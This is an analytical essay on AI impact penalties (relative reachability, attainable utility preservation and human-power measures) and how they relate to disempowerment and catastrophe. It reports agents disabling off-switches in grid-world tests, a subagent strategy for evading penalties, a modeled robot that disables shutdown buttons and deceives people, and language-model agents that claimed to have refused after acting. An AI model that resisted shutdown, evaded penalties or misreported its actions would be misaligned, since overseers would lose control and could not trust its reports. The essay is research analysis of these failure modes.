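A distance that ignores air solves the problem with the cup, but somebody has to choose the distance, and that choice determines what counts as a loss. Suppose the agent breaks a vase and can buy another of the same model. If the distance depends on shape, the replacement might be 0.1 away from the original, for a loss of about 0.10. If the distance depends on who once owned the vase, the replacement might be 3 away, for a loss of 0.95. Armstrong's buckets have the same problem, since the distance between the bathwater and tap water depends on whether anyone treasures the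 bathwater.

The choice matters just as much for human control. In the world with 20 states, suppose a broken vase is at distance 3 from a whole one, while losing human control counts as a distance of only 0.01 because it moves no objects. Breaking the vase then scores about 0.86, and ending human control scores 0.005, down from 0.5.

Measuring the distance between states does not correct the count either. Even if the 99 futures differ only in trivial ways and are almost no distance apart, they still make up 99 entries in the average, and an agent that ends human control still loses them all. Krakovna and colleagues suggest computing RR over a set of representative states, perhaps by having the agent learn separate policies for reaching distinct ones. This might remove the near-duplicates, but the designer would still need a standard for which states are distinct.

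### Does AUP avoid the problem?

Turner has argued that these are problems for relative reachability (RR) but not for attainable utility preservation (AUP). To use RR in the real world, a designer would have to turn observations into states, define a distance between states, and decide which states matter. AUP depends only on the agent's ability to earn its auxiliary rewards, which the designer can define directly on the agent's actions and observations, so an ordinary predictive model would be enough.

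Krakovna objected that most random goals would reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Turner replied that the version he intended for the real world doesn't reward states at all, so arrangements of molecules alone wouldn't determine its behavior.

The grid-world experiments didn't use that version. In them, Turner drew a separate random number for every state, which makes the result depend on the list of states just as RR does. If the agent can stay forever in the best state it can reach, the earlier n/(n + 1) formula for power gives the average losses in the made-up world:

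| Description | Score | Breaking the vase | Ending human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 states | RR | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 20 states | AUP with random rewards | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 states | RR | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 states | AUP with random rewards | 0.009 | 0.09 |

The order reverses for AUP as well, because every state the designer adds is another chance of a high reward. Drawing more reward functions wouldn't help, because it would only give a better estimate of an average that already depends on the list of states. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 draws are enough to estimate an average between 0 and 1 to within 0.1, with at least 95% confidence.

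AUP's leniency towards reversible actions depends on the description too. Turner proved that if an agent can go from one state to another in k steps and return in k steps, its attainable utility in the two states can differ by at most

(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

for any reward function with values between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.996 and k at 1, the limit is 1, out of a possible 250. The guarantee applies only if the agent can get back to exactly the same state. If a state includes the time or the positions of air molecules, it never can, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a small penalty.

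Rewards can be defined on what the agent observes instead of on states. If the agent's camera shows only the vase, there are ten possible observations. Assigning a random reward to each observation gives an average loss of 0.41 for breaking the vase and 0 for ending human control.

Turner has a good reply to this. An agent that takes control may also stop people from switching it off, which changes how well it can pursue almost any goal, including one about what its camera shows. He suspected that AUP would work for advanced agents because nearly all goals depend on power, so it would hardly matter which auxiliary goals were used. If he is right, the score could register a large change in the agent's power under many different descriptions of states. It would be less reliable for harms that barely change the agent's power.

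An example in Turner's thesis suggests that the description still affects the size of the result. He considered an agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge that is rewarded for what it observes after 1,000 steps, and asked whether most reward functions favor leaving the first room. If a reward function can give any number to any screen, the versions that favor leaving outnumber those that favor staying by roughly the ratio of screens outside the room to screens inside it, which is enormous. If the reward depends only on how many of each of four items the agent is carrying, he proves only that the versions that favor leaving outnumber the others by at least three to one. Most reward functions favor leaving under both descriptions, but a designer has to weigh a penalty against a task reward, so the size of an effect matters as well as its direction.

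RR and AUP are also more alike than the dispute suggests. Krakovna and colleagues note that discounted, similarity-based reachability is proportional to the most reward an agent could collect if it earned more for being closer to the target state. So a designer who chooses a distance for RR also chooses a set of auxiliary rewards. With AUP, the designer doesn't have to choose a distance, but still has to choose the rewards some other way.

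One option is to take the rewards used in the penalty from earlier tasks. Turner describes an agent that learns to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. On a later, more ambitious task, its designers use what it learned from the earlier ones to compute the penalty, so it loses reward for tampering with vases, making messes or interfering with the equipment. He speculated that a small sample of such tasks would be enough when the agent can observe only part of its world. This seems more promising than using random rewards on raw camera images. But the penalty covers vases because an earlier task involved them, so to cover human control, the designers would need a task that depended on it.

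### The encoder in SafeLife

SafeLife is the best test of a learned description. The researchers shrank each image of the game and converted it to grayscale before computing the auxiliary reward. The agent's policy used the game's internal data, so the penalty relied on a coarser description than the policy did. Two cells with different colors but equal brightness would have looked the same in the grayscale image.

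AUP's main version got its single number from an *encoder*, a network trained so that a second network could rebuild the picture from its output. The random-projection version instead combined the values in the shrunken picture using random weights. The two versions usually performed differently, which suggests that AUP depends on how the state is described. On append-still-easy, the random version caused about as many side effects as DQN, which had no penalty. On prune-still-easy, it matched PPO on both reward and side effects, so the penalty had no visible benefit. On append-still, it was only slightly worse than the encoder version. Turner and colleagues suggest that the encoder may provide more structure than random weights.

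They also varied the size of the encoding on append-still-easy. When it had more than one number, they combined the numbers into a single auxiliary reward using random weights. The table gives the side-effect scores, averaged over 15 runs, with lower scores being better:

| Levels used in training | 1 number | 4 numbers | 16 numbers | 64 numbers | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.19 | 2.52 | 2.91 | 2.49 | 4.25 |
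| 16 | 2.89 | 3.41 | 4.25 | 3.95 | 4.45 |
| 32 | 3.01 | 3.39 | 3.93 | 4.05 | 4.12 |
| A new level every episode | 3.93 | 4.22 | 3.95 | 4.16 | 5.04 |

AUP had a lower score than PPO in every row, which is some evidence that it can work with various descriptions of states. But the protection varied a lot. With 32 levels, AUP removed 27% of PPO's side effects using the one-number encoding and about 2% using the 64-number encoding.

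The experiment can't separate the quality of the description from the quality of the training, so it doesn't show that coarse descriptions are safer. Turner and colleagues found that rewards based on larger encodings were harder to learn, so the agent probably had worse estimates of what it could attain. They also suspected that one number was too little to describe many levels properly.

The number of auxiliary rewards raises the same difficulty. Two rewards worked about as well as one, with a side-effect score of 2.42, so the collapse came only at four. With eight, the score fell to 1.27, but mainly because the agent did almost none of its task.

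The encoder learned to reconstruct images, not to preserve information about harm, so it tends to retain whatever varies most from one image to the next. This may have suited SafeLife, where the patterns worth protecting are made of visible cells. But a one-number summary could easily omit a serious harm that changed only a few pixels.

### Descriptions learned by large models

Large language models might supply a better description. They learn from what people write, which mentions vases and elections far more often than the positions of individual air molecules. A penalty based on their representations might ignore the air but still distinguish a self-governing country from one that isn't, even if every building is in the same place.

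Little work from 2025 and 2026 seems to test an impact penalty of this kind. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) comes close. It keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces attainable utilities with arbitrary scores, which may come from smaller language models. This removes the need for a list of states, but the penalty can reflect only the distinctions that affect those scores. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) computes a side-effect penalty from the estimated values of states in imagined situations, using AUP's stepwise baseline.

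Work on language-model agents has mostly used other approaches. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers evaluating such agents have mainly asked whether they cause irreversible effects. Some systems also check an agent's actions from outside and block those that are hard to reverse. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) is about reversibility classes for agents' actions. Such classes can be practical for known actions like deleting a file, but somebody has to assign each action to a class, and every step of a harmful plan may look reversible on its own.

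A better vocabulary for describing states wouldn't settle how to count them, either. A language model can describe human control in one sentence or in 99 different ones, and the number of descriptions doesn't measure how much is at stake. People could specify which differences matter, or the model could infer them from what people have written, but the score would then no longer be value-blind.

An agent that has the right concepts may also fail to act on them. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether language-model agents know when not to act, and the best of 17 models scored 59.5%. Some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. A separate penalty might work better than relying on the agent to hold itself back.

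But training an agent against a learned score rewards it for finding the score's mistakes. *RLVP* (2026), which concerns penalties for how an agent carries out its task, warns that if a learned judge assesses compliance, the agent will game the judge instead. Suppose a language model computes the penalty and treats regular elections as the sign that people are in control. An agent could take over the power grid, the banks and the courts but leave the elections in place, and the description of the country would stay the same.

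## Whose options are counted when an AI takes control

Relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility preservation (AUP) measure what the agent can do, not what that country's citizens can do, so even a perfect description of the country wouldn't solve the problem. Reachability is the best result over all the policies the agent could follow, and attainable utility is the most reward the agent could collect. Both formulas treat people as part of the environment. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, criticize both methods for measuring lost options "from the agent's perspective rather than measuring human capability."

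In Turner's example of the seized settlement, the new owner can farm the land, sell what it produces, and achieve most of the old residents' goals. For example, the owner can let them live in their houses again just by opening the gate. So if an auxiliary reward function gives points for having the old residents at home, the owner can collect almost as many points as before the seizure. AUP would measure almost no loss, even though the residents are outside the walls and the owner does not intend to let them in.

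In Turner's drawing of the settlement, the river is polluted, and neither side can get drinking water from it. The agent's options are a reasonable stand-in for people's options when harm ruins something for everyone, as it does here, but not when one side takes something from the other, because the taker keeps its options or gains new ones.

### A takeover in ten states

A made-up world with ten states can show the difference in numbers. Because γ is 1, each state is either reachable or not. At first the agent can bring about six of the states, and people can bring about eight. The table compares three things the agent might do.

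| Plan | Agent's reach | People's reach | Decrease-only RR | Absolute RR | People's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the roads and the power grid | 6 → 10 | 8 → 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Change the locks and keep the keys | 6 → 6 | 8 → 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Build a bridge that everyone can use | 6 → 10 | 8 → 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The agent loses none of its options in the takeover, so decrease-only relative reachability (RR) is 0. Absolute RR also counts the four of ten states that the agent has gained the ability to reach, so it is 0.4. People can no longer reach five of the ten states, but neither score includes this loss of 0.5.

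The agent changes the locks on buildings it could already enter. It can always change them back, so it can still reach the same six states as before. Both penalties are therefore 0, even though people lose as much as they do in the takeover.

When we calculate people's reach, we have to assume that the agent will do what it plans to do. If we assumed instead that it would open the doors for anyone who asked, people would seem to lose nothing when it changed the locks. RR and AUP have a similar flaw in the case of the settlement, because they include what the new owner could do for the residents.

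The example also assumes that nobody was about to switch the agent off. If its off-switch were in one of the locked buildings and people were on their way to use it, changing the locks would leave the agent with far more options than doing nothing would, and an absolute penalty would count that change. Two groups of researchers tested a case like this.

### Two tests with an off-switch

Turner and colleagues built a grid world called Correction, in which the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square. The agent shuts down unless it disables an off-switch by touching it within the first two time steps. It can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so in the best result it leaves the switch alone and never finishes its task.

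Krakovna and colleagues used the same kind of environment, which they called Survival Incentive. They had no results for the stepwise baseline because their method of simulating inaction works only in environments without randomness. The table shows what the agents did in both tests.

| Baseline | Penalty | Survival Incentive | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Decrease-only RR and attainable utility | Left the switch alone | Not tested |
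| Starting state | Absolute attainable utility | Left the switch alone | Disabled it |
| Inaction | Decrease-only RR | Disabled it | Disabled it |
| Inaction | Absolute attainable utility | Left the switch alone | Left the switch alone |
| Stepwise inaction | Decrease-only attainable utility | Not tested | Disabled it |
| Stepwise inaction | Absolute attainable utility, with planning | Not tested | Left the switch alone |
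| Stepwise inaction | Absolute attainable utility, without planning | Not tested | Disabled it |

In Survival Incentive, absolute RR and decrease-only attainable utility fit the same pattern. With the inaction baseline, every agent penalized by a decrease-only version of either measure disabled the switch, and every agent penalized by an absolute version left it alone. The agent penalized by the unreachability score also left the switch alone, presumably because disabling it would prevent the agent from reaching the baseline state, in which the agent is off.

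The decrease-only penalties failed because, compared with being switched off, staying on is a large gain and no loss at all.

Counting gains didn't stop the agent without planning from disabling the off switch, because it compared each action with only a single step of doing nothing. If the only auxiliary reward is a point for every step the agent is on, then at the discount of 0.996 used in these tests, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 250. The planning agents avoided this by simulating inaction up to the ninth time step, when an inactive agent would already be off. The agent without planning left the switch alone only when the penalty weight λ was above 1, and at that weight finishing the task is no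 longer worthwhile.

The two groups disagree about the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that every penalty with this baseline protected the switch, and suggested this was probably because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues found that AUP with this baseline disabled the switch unless λ was above 1, and attributed this to the same problem with delayed effects.

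Different penalty weights may explain part of the conflict. Krakovna's group tuned the weight of each penalty, trying values up to 300, while Turner's group compared the baselines at the default weight (λ) of 0.67. A starting-state penalty may protect the switch only when its weight is high.

The two penalties may also have treated shutdown differently. At the start of Correction, the agent's attainable utilities are high because it still has time to disable the switch. Disabling it keeps them close to those values, while accepting shutdown loses them all, so a penalty that compares against the starting state can favor resistance. In Survival Incentive, shutdown ended the episode, so an agent that accepted it received no later penalties. Krakovna and colleagues note that their result for the inaction baseline didn't hold in another environment, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the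 episode continues. These agents' behavior therefore depends partly on how the simulation represents shutdown.

The tests support counting gains if the aim is to stop an agent from resisting shutdown. But they cover only a case in which the same act gives the agent more options and takes control away from people. An agent that changed the locks could take control away from people without giving itself more options.

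### The price of counting gains

Absolute penalties can discourage good changes, a drawback that Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge. The bridge in the ten-state world is an example, like the chemical plant that could capture carbon dioxide. The bridge and the takeover each give the agent four new states, so absolute RR gives both plans 0.4. If the two plans earn the same task reward, no penalty weight makes the agent build the bridge and reject the takeover. Decrease-only RR can't distinguish between them either, because it gives both plans 0.

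A designer could set a high weight and approve useful projects one at a time. This might be practical for an AI with a narrow job, but somebody would have to work out how each project would affect people's options, because the score leaves that out.

### Power in somebody else's hands

Under Turner's revised penalty, the agent could build a helper that pursued the agent's goal while holding the agent back, a problem he left unsolved. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* looks at how such a *subagent* could get around impact penalties more generally.

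The agent avoids the penalty only if the helper ignores the agent's orders. Otherwise the agent could tell it to pursue any auxiliary goal, and the helper's abilities would count as the agent's. In the ten-state world, the helper might be able to bring about all ten states and leave people with three, while the agent could still bring about only its original six. The agent's penalty would be 0, and the helper would complete the agent's task without any penalty of its own.

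An agent that builds a subagent to hold it back can hide gains in what it can achieve more easily than losses. If the agent has burned down a library, for example, restraining it doesn't make the books recoverable. Subagents can therefore undermine the part of the penalty that discourages gains, which is the part that kept the agent from disabling its off-switch.

One reply is that the agent has to build the helper first. A half-built helper may be a powerful tool that the agent could use for many other goals, and the agent's penalty would rise at that point. Armstrong treats this as a central question. He argues that an agent can avoid the penalty in some situations, and that a superintelligent agent could probably avoid it in most, since nobody has shown that to be impossible. The lack of such a result is a reason not to rely on the penalty, but it doesn't show that an agent could usually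 avoid it.

Designers could also count the power of everything the agent creates, but their definition of "creates" would have to cover a program it wrote, a company it founded and perhaps a politician whose campaign it ran. Alternatively, the penalty could compare facts about the world, such as the number of houses with electricity, instead of agents' abilities. Those facts would change even if a helper, rather than the agent itself, cut off the electricity. But designers would have to list the facts to compare, and RR and AUP were meant to make that kind of list unnecessary.

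Measuring people's options does not require knowing who holds the power. If the number of states people can reach falls from eight to three, they have lost five, whether the agent or its helper caused the loss.

### Counting what people can achieve

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed an AI whose whole purpose would be to increase human power. It would try to put people in a position to achieve many different goals that they might have. It would get no reward for completing tasks, and it wouldn't try to learn what people actually want.

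A goal in their model is a set of states that a person might want to bring about. For each possible goal g, the robot estimates V(g), the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, given how the robot itself is going to behave. This avoids the mistake about the settlement, since an owner who could open the gate but won't adds nothing to the residents' power. The person's power is then

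W = log₂ (the sum over possible goals of V(g)^ζ)

A person who can choose any one of k outcomes with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favors reliable options. With ζ = 2, two certain outcomes give a sum of 2, or 1 bit, while four outcomes, each reachable with probability 1/2, give 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits.

We can apply this to the ten-state world by treating all the people as one person and each state as a goal. The takeover and the new locks each reduce human power from 3 bits to about 1.6, while the bridge raises it to about 3.3. The measure so ranks the bridge above both harmful plans, and neither version of RR could do this.

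The formula follows partly from requirements that Heitzig and Potham place on any such measure. The measure shouldn't depend on how the goals are labeled, it should rise whenever any goal becomes easier to reach, and goals that an action doesn't affect shouldn't influence the comparison. Together with continuity, these requirements lead to a sum with one term per goal. Heitzig and Potham made each term a power of V so that the robot wouldn't change its plans if new uncertainty reduced every probability by the same proportion. In their 2026 paper, they derive the exponent and the logarithm from a fuller set of axioms, though they still choose the simplest workable formula for the chance of reaching a single goal.

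The robot also needs a way to compare different people's power. Let X be the sum inside the logarithm, which is roughly the number of goals a person can reach. At any one moment, the robot prefers situations in which

the sum over people of 1/X^ξ

is smaller. People with few options contribute most to this sum, so the robot has a strong reason to help them. With ξ at 1, two people who each have two options contribute 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot leaves one of them with a single option, that person alone contributes 1, and nothing it gives the other person can make up for the loss.

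This protection can fail when other people gain enough options. Three people with two options each contribute a total of 1.5. If the robot leaves one of them with a single option and gives the others five each, the total falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4. The robot prefers the lower total, so it takes away one person's last choice. A result in the 2026 paper implies that protecting one person's last choice against gains to k others requires ξ to be at least log₂(k + 1), which is about 33 for a world of eight billion people. The paper says its aversion to unequal power might seem extreme, but the usual setting of ξ = 1 would let a robot take away a minority's choices to give other people more.

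### A robot with a key

Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 measure in a small grid world. A person wants to reach a green square but can't open the locked door in the way. The robot can fetch the key. The robot has no information about the green square and counts every open square as a possible goal.

The researchers trained the robot five times from different random starting points. In all five runs it picked up the key, unlocked the door and moved aside so the person could get through. The largest rewards came from giving the person access to areas that had been out of reach.

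In the earlier grid worlds, good behavior mostly meant leaving things alone. Here, the robot found a useful sequence of actions without a task reward, and an absolute AUP penalty might have discouraged it from opening the door. But the world contained only one person, and the robot had nothing to gain by controlling that person. The experiment shows that the measure can lead a robot to help, but not that a robot would turn down power for itself when helping conflicts with gaining power. The paper states that tests in large, safety-critical environments with real people are still needed.

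### When empowering people means managing them

Heitzig and Potham's analysis of other situations is less reassuring. In one, the robot has a pause button and a destroy button, and can disable either. With its help, the person can reach the equivalent of 100 goals. At each step, the robot expects the person to have a 1% chance of pausing it and a 1% chance of destroying it. It usually leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help permanently. If the person could reach only about one goal without its help, the robot disables both buttons. If the chance of destruction falls to 0.1%, the robot leaves both buttons working as long as the person could reach at least about 92 goals without its help.

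So the robot is least willing to accept a pause when people depend on it most. A society that has handed its food supply and electricity to an AI would be in roughly that position, even if the AI had never seized anything. Heitzig and Potham suggest reducing this dependence by making the robot assume a small chance that it will later start acting at random or even against human power, which would give it a reason to prepare people to manage without it.

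The robot may also deceive people. Suppose two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a 75% chance of success. If only one does, the cooperator has a 33% chance and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a 17% chance. Each person therefore does better by doing the opposite of what they expect the other to do. If both expect correctly, one cooperates and the other refuses.

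If the robot can make each of them wrongly expect a refusal, both will cooperate. With the grid world settings, the sum the robot tries to reduce falls from 10 to about 3.6, so the robot prefers the false beliefs. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a separate penalty for the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot's own model predicts.

The robot can also gain power for itself without seeking it. Suppose it is opening a series of boxes, each with ten switches that control different parts of the world. People can read the labels on four, and only the robot can read the other six. The robot hands over the four and keeps the six, because passing on switches that people can't use would delay opening the next box. After ten boxes, people control 40 switches and the robot controls 60. An absolute AUP penalty would count the robot's gain, but the measure of human power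 rises with every box.

Heitzig and Potham point out that the robot deceives people or resists being switched off only when this increases total human power, so they don't think such behavior is clearly undesirable. This defense depends on the robot's estimate being right. People need an off-switch most when the robot has misjudged what is good for them, and that misjudgment could also lead it to disable the switch.

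### What the robot has to know about people

The measure requires a detailed model of how people behave, but no information about what a particular person wants. The 2025 version requires information about how rational people are, what habits and social norms they follow, and what they expect others to do. It also requires a set of possible goals, which the 2025 paper suggests language models could supply. In very large settings, the robot would have to decide who counts as human.

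Mistakes about these things can change the robot's behavior a great deal. Heitzig and Potham calculate that it would offer a person about

(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

options, where β is its estimate of how reliably the person picks the best one. It stops there because it expects a longer list to lead to more mistakes. With ζ at 2, the robot offers about 19 options if β is 3, but only about two if β is 1. A robot that underestimated people could therefore take away most of their choices and calculate that it had made them more powerful.

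Small changes in the formula also affect how many times the model asks for confirmation. For a person who makes mistakes 10% of the time, the 2025 model asks twice before carrying out an order. The 2026 model asks once, because its formula gives more weight to the delay.

The paper warns of "wishful thinking," in which a robot trains itself on a convenient but inaccurate model of the world and the people in it. It calls for independent researchers to try to make the whole system fail before anyone relies on it.

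Using empowerment, the measure of influence that Amodei and colleagues considered, can go badly wrong, even though it might seem safer because it needs no model of people's goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove this in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. An AI that maximized people's empowerment might give them a panel of ten switches for colored lights (10 bits of empowerment) when all they wanted was a button to open or close a door (1 bit).

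The paper also considers a measure of how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. This measure stays high even if somebody rewires the controls so that every goal leads to the wrong result. For example, if the "open" button closes the door and the "close" button opens it, an observer who knows about the wiring can still tell what the person wanted, even though the person never gets it. In simulations of random environments, the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

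Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only a measure of whether people attain their goals can guarantee anything about attainment. They don't claim that any of these measures is a safe objective by itself, and the guarantees apply to real people only as far as the AI's model of them is accurate. They also propose checking systems already in use by comparing how often people get what they are trying to get with how often they would get it by chance. This check would at least test the AI's model against what happens to its users.

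Designers could also use human power as a constraint on an AI that has some other task, which would be closer to an impact penalty. Heitzig and Potham mention requiring that long-term human power never fall below its starting level, but warn that there may be no plan that meets this requirement.

Such a limit would still let an AI replace important options with trivial ones, because the power formula depends on how many goals people can reach and how reliably, and treats all goals alike. Suppose people can reach eight goals, and an AI takes away five of them, including choosing their own government, but gives them five new kinds of entertainment. Their power is 3 bits before and after. Krakovna and colleagues noticed the same weakness in empowerment, which might not change if an agent replaced the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. RR compares states one by one, so it would register the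 lost sushi, but only if the agent itself could no longer bring it back. Designers could give more weight to choosing a government than to entertainment, but that would require information about what people want, which Shah argued they would need anyway.

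## Whether tests with broken vases say anything about catastrophe

Comparing the loss of a government, the loss of some entertainment and a broken vase requires a scale for harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose such a scale for AI agents in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They also use the example of a robot that knocks over a vase. This makes things worse but is "hardly catastrophic," so they want a definition that accounts for how much worse things have become.

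Their scale runs between two values, both judged by what the designer really wants. The *baseline value* is what the future is worth, on average, if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is what it is worth if the world follows a course unrelated to the designer's preferences. An agent's performance V is *η-catastrophic* if

V ≤ baseline value − η × (baseline value − orthogonal value)

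where η is a number from 0 to 1. At η = 0.5, the agent has undone at least half of what makes the designer's world better than an arbitrary one.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the orthogonal value with the computer game Minecraft, in which players build things out of blocks. A player has spent a long time building a city, and the designer then adds an AI to help. Formally, the unrelated course is a random one with the shortest possible computer program. Twelve characters of Python can describe a world of a billion cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block at random, and such a world almost certainly contains no parks or fine buildings. Another short program fills the world with air. Both programs destroy the city, but neither produces the worst world imaginable. A designer with a phobia of spiders would much prefer empty air to a city of spider-shaped buildings. The orthogonal value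 therefore fits the worry about an indifferent AI better than the worst possible value would.

Marklund and colleagues also calculate both values for a small grid world, where the state is a position on the grid, one square is best and another is worst. People have already moved the state fairly close to the best square and will keep moving it closer if nobody deploys an agent. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a loss of 0.1 is about 1% of the drop from one to the other, and a loss of 3.9 is half. They caution that it isn't clear anyone would recognise any path through this grid as a catastrophe, so the example only illustrates the calculation.

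Of the 7.8 drop, about 4.1 comes from the state people have already brought the world to, and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. An agent that froze everything in place would lose the 3.7, or 47% of the drop, without damaging anything, and undiscounted relative reachability (RR) would be 0. RR would also be 0 if the agent kept the world on the worst square forever, because the agent can always move from any square to any other.

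Both reference values depend on human preferences, which RR and attainable utility preservation (AUP) avoid using. Researchers can therefore use η to check a penalty in a world where they know what people want, but it can't replace the penalty. η is also an average over everything the designer is unsure of when building the agent, so researchers can use it to rate a way of making agents but not to measure how catastrophic a particular accident was.

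### Lost value and lost possibilities

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares ways of defining a catastrophe for humanity as a whole. One definition requires the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value, and another the loss of humanity's potential. The η scale measures lost value, whereas reachability seems closer to potential because it concerns what can still happen.

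Greaves tests the idea of potential on a totalitarian regime that takes over the world. Advanced technology will probably keep the regime in power until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. If a free future is worth 100 and life under the regime is worth 0, the best possible future is still worth 100 after the takeover, but the expected value is about 1. Greaves thinks the takeover should count as an existential catastrophe, so potential can't just mean the value of the best possible future.

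RR partly avoids this problem because it uses probabilities. If even the best policy has only a 1% chance of restoring freedom, the reachability of a free future is 0.01, and RR counts nearly the whole loss. But if an AI runs the regime and could dissolve it tomorrow, the reachability of a free future is 1, even if there is only a 1% chance that the AI will choose to dissolve it. This is the same mistake as counting what the settlement's new owner could do for the old residents.

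Greaves considers a similar version of potential, the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course. She objects that many scenarios people fear are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to follow that course. The same objection applies to reachability, with the agent in place of humanity.

A large loss of expected value can also leave most options open. In another of Greaves's examples, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people who live in torment during this century, after which everything returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as in human extinction, but almost every later possibility survives. Greaves says we might exclude such cases by requiring the loss to be permanent, since the realistic dangers are lasting ones. That would make lost options a better proxy for catastrophe. But she concludes that the most sensible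 reading of "potential" is equivalent to expected value, which depends on how likely and how good each future is, whereas RR doesn't include how good a future is.

### The same mechanism on two scales

The case for extrapolating from vases is that small accidents and catastrophes may have the same cause, an objective that leaves something out. The robot's reward leaves out vases, just as the goal of Bostrom's paperclip maker leaves out people. If a penalty protects vases, it might also protect larger things that an objective omits, on which nobody can safely test the penalty first.

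This argument is more convincing for failures than for successes. The agent in the sushi restaurant took away a customer's dinner because its penalty favored the starting state, and that incentive doesn't depend on the restaurant being small. A more capable agent would have more ways to resist change. Small tests are therefore good for ruling out penalties, and they have ruled out several baselines.

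Passing a test shows much less about a penalty than failing one. In a room with four states, the agent has nothing from which to build a helper that could hold it back, so the test can't show whether it would build one. SafeLife is far larger, but it has no other agents to take power from.

The grid worlds also made the baseline easy to calculate. In a world without chance, the agent can run the game forward to see what would have happened if it had done nothing. An agent among real people would have to guess, and its guess about next month could easily be off by more than the effect of a broken vase.

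The people in these tests barely respond to the agent. A pacing human doesn't complain, move the vases to a safer place or reach for the off-switch after seeing something worrying. Disempowerment involves people losing the ability to do such things, so a test for it has to start by giving them that ability.

The agent also had little to gain from causing a large harm. In Turner's tests it earned 1 point for completing its task, and seizing more resources wouldn't have earned it a second point. This difference between the tests and a real catastrophe is probably more serious than the size of the worlds, because the worry is about an agent that benefits from taking control.

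The choice of penalty weight widens the gap between vase tests and catastrophe. Krakovna and colleagues tuned each weight using the designer's true preferences. A designer might be able to do the same for vases, but the resulting weight may not prevent other harms. Suppose that breaking a vase earns an agent an extra 0.2 points and adds 0.5 to its impact score. Any weight above 0.4 stops the agent from breaking the vase. Taking over the building's power supply earns an extra 3 points and adds 0.6 to the score, so preventing it requires a weight above 5. The score ranks the two harms correctly, but with a weight of 1 the agent still takes over the power supply, even though it avoids breaking vases.

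Overman and Bayati replace the fixed weight with one that adjusts while the agent works, and they give formal guarantees on how often violations occur. This could make it much easier to choose a weight without already knowing the right one. But these guarantees don't limit how bad each violation is, and a designer can't learn from a complete takeover and then adjust the weight.

### When a wrong objective becomes dangerous

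Most known cases in which an AI exploited a flaw in its reward did little harm, and designers could usually correct the flaw. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy try to prove when the results would be catastrophic. They study objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. The designer sets the objective in advance, and the agent then learns how its environment works and finds the best policy for that objective.

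In this model, an incompetent agent is safe. If an untrained neural network controls a humanoid robot, the robot will probably fall over and stay there. If a superintelligent robot maximizes a random objective, it may rearrange the world until it no longer resembles the one people built. In the March paper, performance is catastrophic when it falls below a threshold T, which is set between these two outcomes.

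Its main theorem says that staying above the threshold requires an objective with at least

(1/p) × [T log₂(T/b) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here b is roughly the value of optimizing an unrelated objective, with an allowance for how much that value varies. To find p, take the best chance a capable agent would have of bringing about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Then p is the highest such figure for any outcome. When p is small, the objective needs to cover many acceptable outcomes, because the agent probably can't achieve the first one on the list.

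For example, if T is 0.5 and b is 0.01, the part in brackets is about 2.3. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photograph files. If p is one in a trillion, it needs about 290 gigabytes.

Marklund and colleagues expect the amount of information required in the real world to be prohibitive. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem concerns only the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be much less than a complete description of one. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking one out takes about 10 bits. Whether the requirement is prohibitive therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are in the real world and how hard they are to achieve, which the theorem doesn't establish.

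The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one broken vase is bad learns nothing about the next. A second theorem relaxes this by letting the agent generalize perfectly within groups of outcomes, but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that this is still extreme and leave more realistic generalization to future work. They also leave open what happens when people keep correcting the objective, or when a system stops learning before deployment and isn't explicitly maximizing anything.

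It is unclear whether the result applies to impact penalties. The proof assumes that the objective contains no information about the environment beyond what the designer's preferences reveal. RR and AUP don't fit this assumption, because they depend on what the agent can achieve in its actual environment. The proof also assumes that what is achievable has no connection with what people want, whereas researchers who work on side effects hope that the present world already reflects human preferences. The later paper on the η scale makes a similar point about what happens when nobody deploys an agent. A penalty based on that outcome might therefore include information about people's preferences that no designer wrote down.

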